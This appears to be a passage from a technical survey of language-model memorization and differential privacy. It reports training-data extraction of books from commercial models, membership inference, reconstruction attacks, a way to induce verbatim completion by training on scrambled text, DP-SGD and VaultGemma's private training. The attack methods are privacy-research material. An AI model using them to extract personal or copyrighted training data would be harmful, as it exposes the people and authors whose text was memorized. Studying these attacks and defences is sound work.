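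Cooper and colleagues tried the method on OLMo 2, an open model whose training data is public. They tested the 32-billion-parameter version on 10,000 Wikipedia passages it had trained on. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the suffixes exactly. The model had at least a 0.001 probability of producing an exact copy for 1.42% of the suffixes, or 2.57% when near copies also counted. The rates were close to zero on Wikipedia text from after training ended.

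Near copies also weaken the argument that a developer can make memorization harmless with a filter that blocks exact matches to the training data. Such a filter would miss a passage that differs by one space. Cooper and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 2 on *The Great Gatsby* and found that 1,606 passages counted as extractable from the largest version only if near copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce an exact copy at all under the sampling rule. Many of the differences were as small as the spacing around a dash.

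In the hospital's case, a letter that differs from the original by only a comma reveals the same diagnosis. A filter with looser matching would catch more of these near copies, but would also block more legitimate quotations and stock phrases. Filtering also leaves the memorized text in the weights, so it doesn't protect against anyone who obtains them.

### Extracting books from commercial models

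Passages of 50 tokens reveal little about how much of a long document a model can reproduce. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, could reproduce nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short opening. Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether commercial models, which have safeguards against such copying, could do the same. In August and September 2025 they tried four models on thirteen books, eleven of them in copyright in the United States. They supplied a short passage from the beginning of each book and counted as extracted only text that the model produced.

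Their measure, near-verbatim recall, is the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in the right order within long, nearly exact passages. A passage counts only if at least 100 of its words match. For the Harry Potter novel the results were:

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest extracted passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
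| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each model and generally reported the run that extracted the most, so the table does not rank the models. The Harry Potter novel was an extreme case. Most experiments on the eleven in-copyright books gave a recall of 10% or less, even though the researchers had mainly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized unusually well. Even a low percentage can be a lot of text, since 4.0% of the Harry Potter novel is about 3,200 words.

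Safeguards reduced extraction but did not reliably prevent it. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages describe 2025 systems. Courts in several copyright cases are considering whether text memorized in a model, or reproduced in its output, counts as an infringing copy.

The companies do not publish their training data, so Ahmed and colleagues used the length and accuracy of the copies to infer that the books were in it. As a check, they tried to extract a novel published in July 2025, after the four models' training data ended, and failed with all four.

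### Completing text that was not in the training data

A language model can sometimes complete a passage it never trained on, so an exact copy in its output doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model and found about 150,000 passages of 50 tokens whose second half it completed exactly. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. In experiments of this kind, the new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages.

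Much of this came from near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of a random sample of the surviving passages and found some for every passage. When they deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the passages. Most of those were predictable sequences, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on a small version of OLMo 2 and found that many of the memorized passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to exist in many slightly different versions.

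A second experiment showed that someone can produce the effect on purpose. The researchers took texts too recent to have been in the models' training data and created up to 2,000 scrambled versions of each. In one test, they replaced every second token with a random one, so no two consecutive tokens of the original remained. After brief further training on the scrambled versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete the original text exactly, although a search of the training data would not have found that text.

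Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that extraction can still be evidence despite these results, but that the tester has to compare training passages with similar passages the model cannot have memorized. They did this for OLMo 2 with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. Each prompt had 50 tokens, and the model had to produce the next 10 or 50 tokens exactly.

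| Length of the suffix | Reproduced from training passages | Rate for later passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

About a quarter of the apparent extraction could be ordinary prediction with 10 tokens, but almost none of it with 50. The rate of 0.04% rests on a single reproduced passage, which turned out to have been in the training data. Hayes and Swanberg's email study had found a similar gap. For 4.4% of the training emails, Pythia had a 90% chance of producing the email within 500,000 attempts. The same was true of only 0.3% of emails from outside its training data.

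The comparison can also limit false claims. The tester computes p for N passages from outside the training data and sets the threshold at the K-th highest value. If another outside passage comes from the same population, its value is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most K/(N + 1). With 5,000 comparison passages and K = 5, this is about 0.1%. The bound holds for any method of extraction, but it fails if the comparison passages differ from the tested passages in ways that affect p, as in the flawed membership tests that compared old texts with new ones.

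This answers the objection for most long passages, if a tester can find suitable passages for comparison. Liu and colleagues' results still matter to anyone who wants to remove data from a model. If a patient asks the hospital to delete a letter, and three later letters repeat its main paragraph, retraining without the first letter may change very little.

### Why extraction and membership inference can disagree

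If a model reproduces a long, unusual passage, that passage or something very close to it was in the training data. Failure to reproduce a passage does not show that it was absent, because a model can memorize text that it will practically never output.

Cooper and colleagues measured how much text falls into this category. They computed p for overlapping passages throughout *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, and for passages from a later book by the same author. They removed quotations of older text from the later book and used the highest p among its remaining passages as the threshold for memorization. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Only 12.3% of the book could be extracted word for word with 95% probability within 100,000 attempts per passage.

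The thresholds for the books in this experiment lay between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of appearing, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The 68.5% depends on the choice of the later book, and unlike in the Wikipedia test, there is no proven limit on the false positive rate. But even at a threshold 100,000 times higher, the figure was 55.6%.

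Extraction depends on how probable a passage is under the model, while membership inference, at least in its stronger forms, depends on how much training on the passage raised that probability. The two attacks can therefore rank the same passages in opposite orders.

Suppose thousands of the hospital's letters contain the same consent clause. The model gives the clause a probability of 0.9 whether or not one particular letter was in the training data. Anyone can extract the clause, but that doesn't help them determine whether the letter was included. Suppose also that only one letter contains a sentence about a rare complication. Reference models trained without that letter might give the sentence a probability of 10⁻³⁰, and models trained with it 10⁻²⁰. If these values vary little within each group of models, a probability near 10⁻²⁰ is strong evidence that the letter was in the training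 data, although the model will almost certainly never output the sentence.

A low extraction rate therefore does not rule out membership inference, and extraction may still be possible when a membership attack is weak. In their GPT-2 experiments, Hayes and colleagues also found that membership inference was less directly linked to related privacy measures than earlier work had suggested.

Differential privacy limits how much one unit of data can affect the model. If that unit is a single letter, the guarantee limits how well anyone can reconstruct the sentence about the rare complication. But it does little to stop the model from memorizing the consent clause, because removing one letter leaves thousands of copies of the clause in the training data.

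## Differentially private training and what it proves

Differential privacy compares the models that a training procedure could produce from two neighbouring datasets, which differ in a single privacy unit. For now, the unit is one record, such as an X-ray. If D is the hospital's dataset, D′ might be the same dataset without one patient's X-ray.

A random training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set E of possible models,

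Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. E can be any set of models, such as all those that give the patient's X-ray a loss below 0.1. Suppose training without the X-ray produces such a model 10% of the time. If ε is 0.5 and δ is negligible, training with the X-ray produces one at most 16.5% of the time.

The probabilities come only from the randomness in training. The data are fixed, and the attacker may know every record except the one in question. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) calls this attacker an informed adversary. The paper acknowledges that anyone is unlikely to know so much, but a limit on this attacker also applies to anyone who knows less. Training has to be random because, if M always returned the same model for the same data, an informed adversary could train one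 model with the X-ray and one without it, and see which matched the hospital's.

The original definition had no δ. Wu and colleagues describe δ as the probability of a catastrophic privacy failure, and Abadi, McMahan and colleagues prefer a value below one divided by the number of records in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). To see why, suppose the hospital publishes one of its 10,000 X-rays at random. This satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000, because each patient has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed, but it always exposes someone. In practice, δ is often around 10⁻⁵ or smaller.

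Some researchers define neighbours by adding or removing a record, and others by replacing one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a procedure with ε = 2 under the first definition may have an ε of up to 4 under the second. Reported values of ε are comparable only if they are based on the same definition of neighbours and the same privacy unit.

### Facts about the population

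Differential privacy still allows people to learn facts about the population. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) gives the example of publishing a noisy average cholesterol level. Suppose a hospital averages the values of 1,000 patients and caps each value at 10 millimoles per litre. Replacing one patient then moves the average by at most 0.01, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 largely hides that change. But if cholesterol varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1, the average already has a standard error of about 0.03 as an estimate for the population, so the noise makes the estimate only slightly less accurate.

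In the same way, a privately trained classifier can still learn the earlier example's link between a faint shadow and pneumonia. Private training guarantees only that guessing a patient's diagnosis from the classifier would have been almost as easy if the patient's X-ray had not been in the training data.

Accurate statistics and privacy do conflict when the hospital publishes many values at once. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of normally distributed data from n people, with d measurements for each person. A private method with ε = 0.1 can achieve a typical error of about √d/n per average. With one measurement and 1,000 patients, this is far below the ordinary sampling error. When d is larger than n, however, the privacy error exceeds the sampling error, and choosing a different definition of privacy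 does not avoid it. The paper proves that any method with a much smaller error lets an attacker identify at least one member with high probability while almost never accusing a non-member.

### The bound on membership inference

Let E be the set of all models for which a given membership attack answers "member". The probability that the hospital's model falls in E is the attack's TPR if the hospital trained on the record, and its FPR if it did not. Putting both into the definition gives

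TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

The attack can be any procedure at all, since the definition holds for every set E.

A second bound comes from the models for which the attack answers "non-member". Applying the definition to this set, with the two datasets swapped, gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ,

which rearranges to

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − δ − FPR).

The first bound is tighter at low false positive rates and the second at high ones. Suppose δ is negligible and the attacker tolerates an FPR of 0.1%. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so the TPR is at most 0.74%. At ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981 and the first bound is 298%, so it rules out nothing. The second bound is tighter in this case, but it still allows a TPR of 99.97%.

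*That which we call private* (2019) credits the first bound to Hall and colleagues and uses it to limit the gap between TPR and FPR. With that bound alone, the gap at ε = 2 could be as large as 86%. The second bound lowers this maximum to 76%, which occurs at an FPR of about 12% and a TPR of about 88%. An attacker who faces equal numbers of members and non-members can therefore be right at most 88% of the time. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) solves the same two inequalities for ε, so auditors can use the error rates of a real attack to calculate a lower bound on the true ε.

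With δ = 0, training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given model with a record as without it. The likelihood ratio of 20 in the earlier LiRA example therefore requires an ε of at least 3. The bound also limits how much an attacker can learn about one person. At ε = 2, an attacker who starts with a 1% probability that a patient is in the training data can raise it to at most 7% by seeing the model, and one who starts at 50% can reach at most 88%.

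### The bound on reconstruction

Suppose one of the hospital's letters contains a random six-digit code, and the attacker knows the rest of the letter and all other training data. The baseline κ is the probability that the attacker's best guess is right without the model. In this example, κ is one in a million.

To bound the attacker's success, fix one possible code s and let E be the set of models that lead the attacker to guess s. If s is the true code, the probability that the model falls in E is at most e^ε times what it would be for a model trained without the letter, plus δ. Now average over all possible codes. A model trained without the letter contains no information about the code, so an attacker who guesses from that model succeeds with a probability of at most κ. The attacker who sees the real model therefore succeeds with a probability of at most

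e^ε · κ + δ.

Balle and colleagues proved this for δ = 0, including for guesses that only have to be close to the secret. At ε = 8 and a negligible δ, the attacker has at most a 0.3% chance of finding the six-digit code. The table compares this bound with the limits on membership inference.

| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest accuracy with equal numbers of members and non-members | Highest probability of recovering a six-digit code |
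|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 73.1% | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 88.1% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 98.2% | 0.005% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.995% | 2.2% |

An ε of 8 thus guarantees almost no protection against membership inference but strong protection against extraction of the code. Membership is a yes-or-no fact, and the attacker may already have a 50% chance of guessing it. The code has a million possible values, so the model would have to reveal much more for the attacker to identify it. The bound on extracting the code stops limiting the attacker only at ε ≈ 13.8, where e^ε reaches a million.

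The right ε therefore depends on what the data holder wants to hide. For the lung clinic's X-rays, membership itself is sensitive, so ε has to be small. On a social network, everybody may know who the members are, and Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023) point out in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* that the danger there is the recovery of privately shared photos or messages. A much larger ε can be enough to protect against that.

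The bound depends as much on what the attacker already knows as on ε, and it is weaker for secrets that are easier to guess than a random code. If the attacker wants a four-digit number, κ is 1 in 10,000, and at ε = 8 the bound rises to about 30%. If the secret is a diagnosis and the attacker already knows it is one of three, ε = 8 proves almost nothing.

The baseline κ also depends on the most common value, which can make the bound misleading. Suppose patients choose their own codes and 1% of them choose 123456. Then κ is 1%, and at ε = 8 the bound doesn't rule out any attack, even one that recovers only the rare codes, which would be more impressive. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (2025) makes this criticism and instead computes the baseline for the attacker's specific guess.

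Experiments also suggest that reconstruction attacks need a much larger ε to succeed than membership inference does. Balle and colleagues gave an attacker every training image except one. The attacker trained many models, each with a different stand-in for the missing image, and then trained a separate neural network to infer the missing image from a model's weights. This attack recovered recognizable images from ordinary classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, but failed against differentially private models even when ε was large. That failure alone is weak evidence, because the attack also failed against ordinary models when the attacker did not know their initial weights.

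Hayes and colleagues tried a stronger attack using the noisy gradient from every training step. It began to recover handwritten digits well only somewhere between ε = 100 and ε = 1,000, and small photographs between 1,000 and 10,000. These attackers knew little about the missing image beforehand, but an attacker who only has to choose among ten candidates can succeed at a far lower ε.

### DP-SGD step by step

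The bounds apply to any training procedure that satisfies the definition. Abadi and colleagues satisfy it by adding noise during training. They explain that the simplest approach, adding noise to the finished weights after normal training, works poorly because nobody has a useful limit on how far one example can move a neural network's weights. A proof would therefore require enough noise to ruin the model.

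Their method, DP-SGD, modifies ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random batch of examples. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 X-rays and sets the sampling rate q to 1%. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. **Random batch.** The program includes each X-ray in the batch with probability 1%, independently of the others. A batch has about 100 X-rays, but the number varies.
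2. **Per-example gradients.** For each X-ray in the batch, the program computes a separate gradient of the loss. Ordinary training needs only their average.
3. **Clipping.** If a gradient is longer than a limit C in the ℓ2 norm, the program shortens it to length C without changing its direction. Shorter gradients stay as they are.
4. **Noise.** The program adds up the clipped gradients, then adds random noise to every coordinate of the sum. The noise has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The program then divides by the expected batch size, 100.
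5. **Update.** The program moves the weights a small step against this noisy average gradient.

After T such steps, the hospital keeps the final weights and computes ε for a chosen δ from q, σ and T.

Clipping is necessary because gradients have no natural maximum size. An unusual X-ray that the model gets badly wrong can have a gradient 50 times as long as the others, and a moderate amount of noise would not hide its effect on the update. After clipping, adding or removing one X-ray changes the sum by at most C, however unusual the X-ray is. Developers also clip gradients for reasons other than privacy, but they can then clip after averaging, which does not limit one example's share of the average.

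The privacy guarantee depends on σ, called the noise multiplier, and not directly on C. If the hospital doubles C, one X-ray can have twice the effect, but the noise also doubles. C still affects accuracy, because a small C distorts many gradients and a large C adds more noise than is needed to hide most of them.

Larger batches make the noise less harmful. The noise in the sum stays the same, so after division by the batch size it is ten times smaller with 1,000 X-rays than with 100. But larger batches also raise the sampling rate, which gives each X-ray more chances to influence the model.

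### Trade-off curves

Suppose an informed adversary watches the training and knows every gradient in the batch except the target's. Suppose also, for now, that every batch contains the whole dataset. After one training step, the adversary can subtract the known gradients from the noisy sum. This leaves only noise if the target is not in the dataset, and noise plus the target's clipped gradient, which has a length of at most C, if it is.

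Only the component of the remainder along the target's gradient matters, because the noise in all other directions has the same distribution whether or not the target is present. Divided by σC, this component has a standard normal distribution if the target is absent, and the same distribution shifted by at most 1/σ if the target is present. The adversary has to tell from a single draw which of the two distributions it came from.

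Let μ be the distance between the two curves. The best test answers "member" when the number exceeds some threshold t. Its FPR is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ is the normal distribution function introduced earlier. Its TPR is 1 − Φ(t − μ). Eliminating t gives

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

At an FPR of 0.1%, Φ⁻¹(FPR) is about −3.09. With μ = 1, the TPR is Φ(−3.09 + 1), or about 1.8%. The two score distributions in the LiRA example were two standard deviations apart, which corresponds to μ = 2 and gives a TPR of about 14%.

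A trade-off curve gives the highest possible TPR at each FPR. (Many papers plot the false negative rate, 1 − TPR, instead.) The pair (ε, δ) corresponds to one such curve, made up of the two straight lines from the membership bounds. Dong and colleagues proposed using the whole curve as the privacy guarantee. They call a procedure μ-Gaussian differentially private if no attack can do better than the curve for two normal distributions at distance μ. The same curve appears in randomized smoothing, which adds noise to the input.

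### How the total builds up

Each training step reveals a little about the same X-rays, so the hospital has to account for all the steps together, which is called composition. The simplest rule adds the parameters, so if one step has (ε₁, δ₁) and another has (ε₂, δ₂), the two together have at most (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂). Over thousands of steps, the totals become too large to give a useful privacy guarantee.

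The sum is too pessimistic because it assumes that every step is as revealing as possible. In reality the noise sometimes makes the target look present and sometimes absent, and these errors partly cancel. For Gaussian steps the exact rule is simple. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, use it in the form

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²).

With σ = 4, one step on the full dataset has μ = 0.25. Sixteen steps together have μ = 1, whereas adding up their values would give 4. But 10,000 steps have μ = 25, which leaves almost no privacy.

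Random batches make long training possible. At q = 1%, a given X-ray is absent from 99 steps out of 100 on average, and the attacker doesn't know which ones. Those steps leak no information about it. For small q and enough noise, the total μ is roughly q√T/σ. With 10,000 steps and σ = 4, random batches lower μ from 25 to about 0.25.

The developer can estimate ε with a similar rule of thumb:

ε ≈ q · √(T · log(1/δ)) / σ.

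Quadrupling the number of training steps doubles ε, and doubling the noise halves it. The formula shows how these quantities are related but isn't accurate enough to serve as a guarantee, so developers compute the guarantee with a program called a privacy accountant.

A better accountant can improve the guarantee without changing the training. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best general composition theorem before Abadi and colleagues gave ε = 9.34, which allows a TPR of nearly 100% at an FPR of 0.1%. Abadi and colleagues tracked the privacy loss, the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's probabilities with and without the record. They bounded its moments, which are averages that describe the shape of its distribution. These bounds add up over the steps and limit the chance of a large total loss more tightly. For the same training run, they obtained ε = 1.26, which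 limits the TPR to about 0.35% at the same FPR. Later accountants compute the total loss numerically and are tighter still.

The accounting is valid only if the program draws its batches by independent sampling, as the proof assumes. Most software instead shuffles the dataset once per epoch and cuts it into equal batches, because independent sampling is slow on large datasets and produces batches of varying size. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, note that most implementations shuffle but report the ε for independent sampling. Abadi and colleagues also used shuffled batches. Chua and colleagues had already shown that shuffling can have weaker provable guarantees, so the reported ε may be too low for the trained model.

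Ertan and van Dijk also prove that, for a single shuffled epoch of M steps, an informed adversary who sees every update has a substantial advantage if the noise level σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). With 10,000 steps, this threshold is about 0.23. Below it, the adversary can correctly tell members from non-members at least 73% of the time, given equal numbers of each, no matter which privacy accountant is used. A similar limit holds for independent sampling.

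This adversary sees much more than a user of the hospital's service. Hayes and colleagues point out that the usual privacy proof for DP-SGD treats all the noisy gradients as public, although most developers release only the final model. In some simple settings, researchers have proved a stronger guarantee for the final model alone. For neural networks in general, the hospital must rely on the weaker guarantee that covers all the gradients, which may overstate what an outsider can learn.

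### What a single ε hides

A single pair (ε, δ) can make a training run look much less private than it is. For example, a procedure with the Gaussian curve for μ = 1 has an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. On equal numbers of members and non-members, this pair alone guarantees only that no attack is right more than 98.8% of the time, while the full curve lowers that limit to 69%. At an FPR of 0.1%, the upper bound on TPR is about 8% from the pair and 1.8% from the curve.

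The difference arises because many procedures satisfy the same (ε, δ) pair, including some that leak much more than Gaussian noise does. Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, therefore recommend that developers report μ. They find that one suitably computed value of μ describes DP-SGD's whole privacy curve almost exactly. Reporting μ also spares readers from comparing values of ε at different values of δ.

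Trade-off curves also give tighter limits on reconstruction. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) prove in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that one can read the highest possible success rate off the curve by substituting the baseline κ for the FPR. The two straight lines for (ε, δ) give e^ε · κ + δ again, and a second limit for large κ. The Gaussian curve gives Φ(Φ⁻¹(κ) + μ). If an attacker has to pick the right record from ten equally likely candidates, μ = 1 limits the success rate to 39%, while the (ε, δ) pair with ε = 4.4 would allow 99%.

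Kulynych and colleagues applied their bound to state-level data from the 2020 US census, released with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. They estimated how much the release could improve an attacker's chance of inferring a personal attribute in the worst case. A standard analysis based on ε and δ gives more than 99 percentage points, an earlier numerical method gives 73, and the new bound gives 52. In a text-classification task, the tighter bound let them train with about 20% less noise at the same level of risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70%.

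Two DP-SGD runs with the same ε and δ can differ. Hayes and colleagues trained models on handwritten digits for 100 steps and let an attacker choose among ten candidate images. They varied the sampling rate and adjusted the noise to keep ε at 4 and δ at 10⁻⁵.

| Sampling rate | Proven limit on the attacker's success | Success of their best attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 20% | about 15% |
| 99% | about 35% | about 32% |

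An attacker who guessed at random would succeed 10% of the time, so κ = 0.1. At ε = 4, the simple bound e^ε · κ is more than 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The attack's success rate came close to the tighter bounds, so better proofs couldn't lower them by much in this setting.

Researchers disagree about how serious a problem it is to interpret ε. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that people with a background in statistics can develop a good intuition for ε through its connection to hypothesis tests, and that research on real attacks helps show how current risks compare with worst-case bounds. Kulynych and colleagues are less satisfied with current practice, because many developers simply aim for an ε below 10, and standard conversions turn such values into nearly meaningless guarantees. The two positions are compatible if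 developers also publish the sampling rate, noise multiplier and number of steps, from which anyone can compute the whole curve.

### What happens after training

Once the hospital has a private model, nobody can weaken the guarantee by processing that model further without the training data. This property is called post-processing. For example, the hospital might compress the model, or an attacker might run a program on its weights. In either case, any set of results corresponds to the set of models that produce them, and the definition of differential privacy already covers every set of models.

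The guarantee therefore holds no matter how many queries an attacker sends, even if the hospital publishes the weights. It also holds after fine-tuning on unrelated public images, because that is post-processing too. Information from other sources does not break it either, since the informed adversary already knows all the other records.

Any further use of the training data has to be counted in the privacy guarantee. If the hospital trains a second model on the same X-rays, an attacker can study both models, so their guarantees have to be combined by composition. The same applies if a developer trains twenty versions with different settings and keeps the best one, because the choice depends on all twenty runs. The ε of the chosen run alone does not account for this.

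The noise also has to stay secret. If the hospital published the random seed that generated it, an attacker could subtract the noise from the gradients.

### Copies and the privacy unit

Many datasets contain several records about the same person. Suppose the hospital's letters include five copies of one letter, and the privacy unit is a single letter. Removing every copy then takes five steps, one letter at a time. With δ = 0, each step changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so all five together change it by at most a factor of e^(5ε).

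Under group privacy, k copies multiply ε by k, so five copies at ε = 2 have an ε of 10. The highest possible TPR at an FPR of 0.1% then rises from 0.74% to almost 100%. If the letter contains the six-digit code, the upper limit on the chance of recovering the code rises from 0.0007% to 2.2%.

A non-zero δ grows much faster than ε. Each removal multiplies the running total by e^ε and adds another δ. For five copies at ε = 2, the total is about 3,400 times the original δ. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would become 3.4%, which is far too large for a meaningful guarantee. On the Gaussian curve, k copies multiply μ by k.

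The hospital can avoid this loss by making the patient the privacy unit. The program then has to sample patients instead of letters, combine the gradients of each patient's letters, and clip the combined gradient to length C. A patient with fifty letters can then influence a training step no more than a patient with one. This usually makes the model less accurate, because patients with many letters contribute less to it than before.

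Choosing the patient as the unit still leaves some information about a person outside the guarantee. A letter about a woman's inherited illness may also reveal something about her brother, and a doctor may copy a paragraph from one patient's file into another's. The guarantee for the brother covers only the letters in his own file. Kulynych and colleagues therefore require a privacy unit to include all data containing information about the person or secret it is meant to protect. This is fairly easy with X-rays, since each image shows one patient, but in a large collection of free text nobody may know where all the references to a person are.

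## What private training has cost and prevented in practice

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained with DP-SGD from the start. Google described it as the largest open model of this kind at the time, and no larger one seems to have appeared since. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of private pretraining. Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on large amounts of general text. Many developers use differential privacy only in fine-tuning, the shorter phase that follows, in which they adapt the model to a particular task or dataset.

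### How Google trained VaultGemma

The technical report *VaultGemma* (2025) gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 780 words. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each batch, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes over the 13-trillion-token dataset already used for Gemma 2.

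The batches had to be this large because DP-SGD adds noise to every weight. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 gave the noise in each coordinate a standard deviation of 0.614C, where C is the clipping limit. Over a billion coordinates, the noise has a total length of about 19,000C. Even if all the gradients in a batch pointed in the same direction, their sum would be at most 5,000C for 5,000 sequences and 518,000C for 518,000. Training can work with more noise than this comparison suggests, because most of the noise points in directions that have little to do with the gradient, but the noise would still be far too large at ordinary batch sizes.

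Developers of ordinary language models use scaling laws to predict the loss from the size of the model and the amount of training. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, describe a scaling law for private training. It predicts the loss from the model size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise divided by the batch size. For each combination of model size and noise-batch ratio, the researchers made seven runs with different learning rates and fitted a parabola to the results to find the best rate. They also made five runs of different lengths and fitted the curve

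L = E + A/T^α,

where L is the loss, T is the number of steps, and E, A and α are fitted constants. The law predicted VaultGemma's final loss to within 1%.

According to Sinha and McKenna, a developer with a fixed computing budget should train a much smaller model with much larger batches than would be best without privacy. They also found that raising ε soon stops helping unless the developer adds data or computing power.

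Google first loaded VaultGemma's training data in uniform batches, then switched to a form of independent sampling that pads or trims each batch to a fixed size. Google's privacy accounting covers this method, so VaultGemma avoids the mismatch between sampling and accounting that Ertan and van Dijk found in most implementations.

### What the guarantee cost

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four endings to a passage. ARC-Easy has school science questions, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, and TriviaQA has factual questions with no answer options.

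| Benchmark | Random guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| ARC-Easy | about 25% | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| BoolQ | 50% | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| TriviaQA | about 0% | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 1B on TriviaQA, where it answered fewer than a third as many questions correctly.

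Privacy may not account for the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. The smallest Gemma 2 model was trained on the same data but has twice as many parameters. Google has not published an otherwise identical model trained without differential privacy, which would isolate the effect of privacy.

Ramesh and colleagues measured how often the models' writing was false. They gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the text. A program then checked each claim in the text against the real article. On 231 science articles created after 2020, the real article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, 50.3% of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2's, and 39.1% of GPT-2's. VaultGemma had probably trained on these articles, and GPT-2 could not have. On articles about recent AI products, VaultGemma did much better than GPT-2 (43.2% against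 27.7%) but still worse than Gemma 2 (49.4%).

An automatic judge assigned these scores, and it agreed only loosely with human readers about which claims had support. The human readers assessed a different pair of models, one fine-tuned with differential privacy and one without, and also found more unsupported claims in the private one.

The likely cause is that noisy training makes a model less certain. In the fine-tuning experiments, the private models spread their probability over more candidate tokens. This may also help explain why private models copy less, since verbatim copying requires a high probability for nearly every token. The flatter distribution leaves more probability for wrong answers.

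### What the memorization tests found

Google ran the standard extraction test, with prefixes and suffixes of 50 tokens, on about a million random samples from VaultGemma's training data. It found no exact copies and no near copies, which it defined as differing from the original by at most 10%, so the true rate for such samples is very likely below 0.0003%. All the non-private Gemma models had measurable rates of memorization.

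Random samples mostly contain text that occurs once or a few times, which models rarely memorize. Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, therefore tested text that is easier to memorize, using 14,460 sequences of 100 tokens that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The first half of each sequence has only one continuation in the Pile, and they excluded sequences whose second half was repetitive or already contained in the first.

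VaultGemma completed 7.6% of these sequences exactly, compared with 10.9% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model of about VaultGemma's size. With five attempts per sequence, the rates rose to 9.8% for VaultGemma and 13.6% for Gemma 2. Private training thus seems to have reduced the copying of frequent text by about 30%, although both comparisons are imperfect because Gemma 2 is larger and Llama was trained on different data.

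Google's results and those of Diwan and colleagues are compatible if frequent sequences made up a small enough share of Google's samples. If more than about one in 25,000 of those samples had been sequences like those in the Pile test, Google should have found some exact copies.

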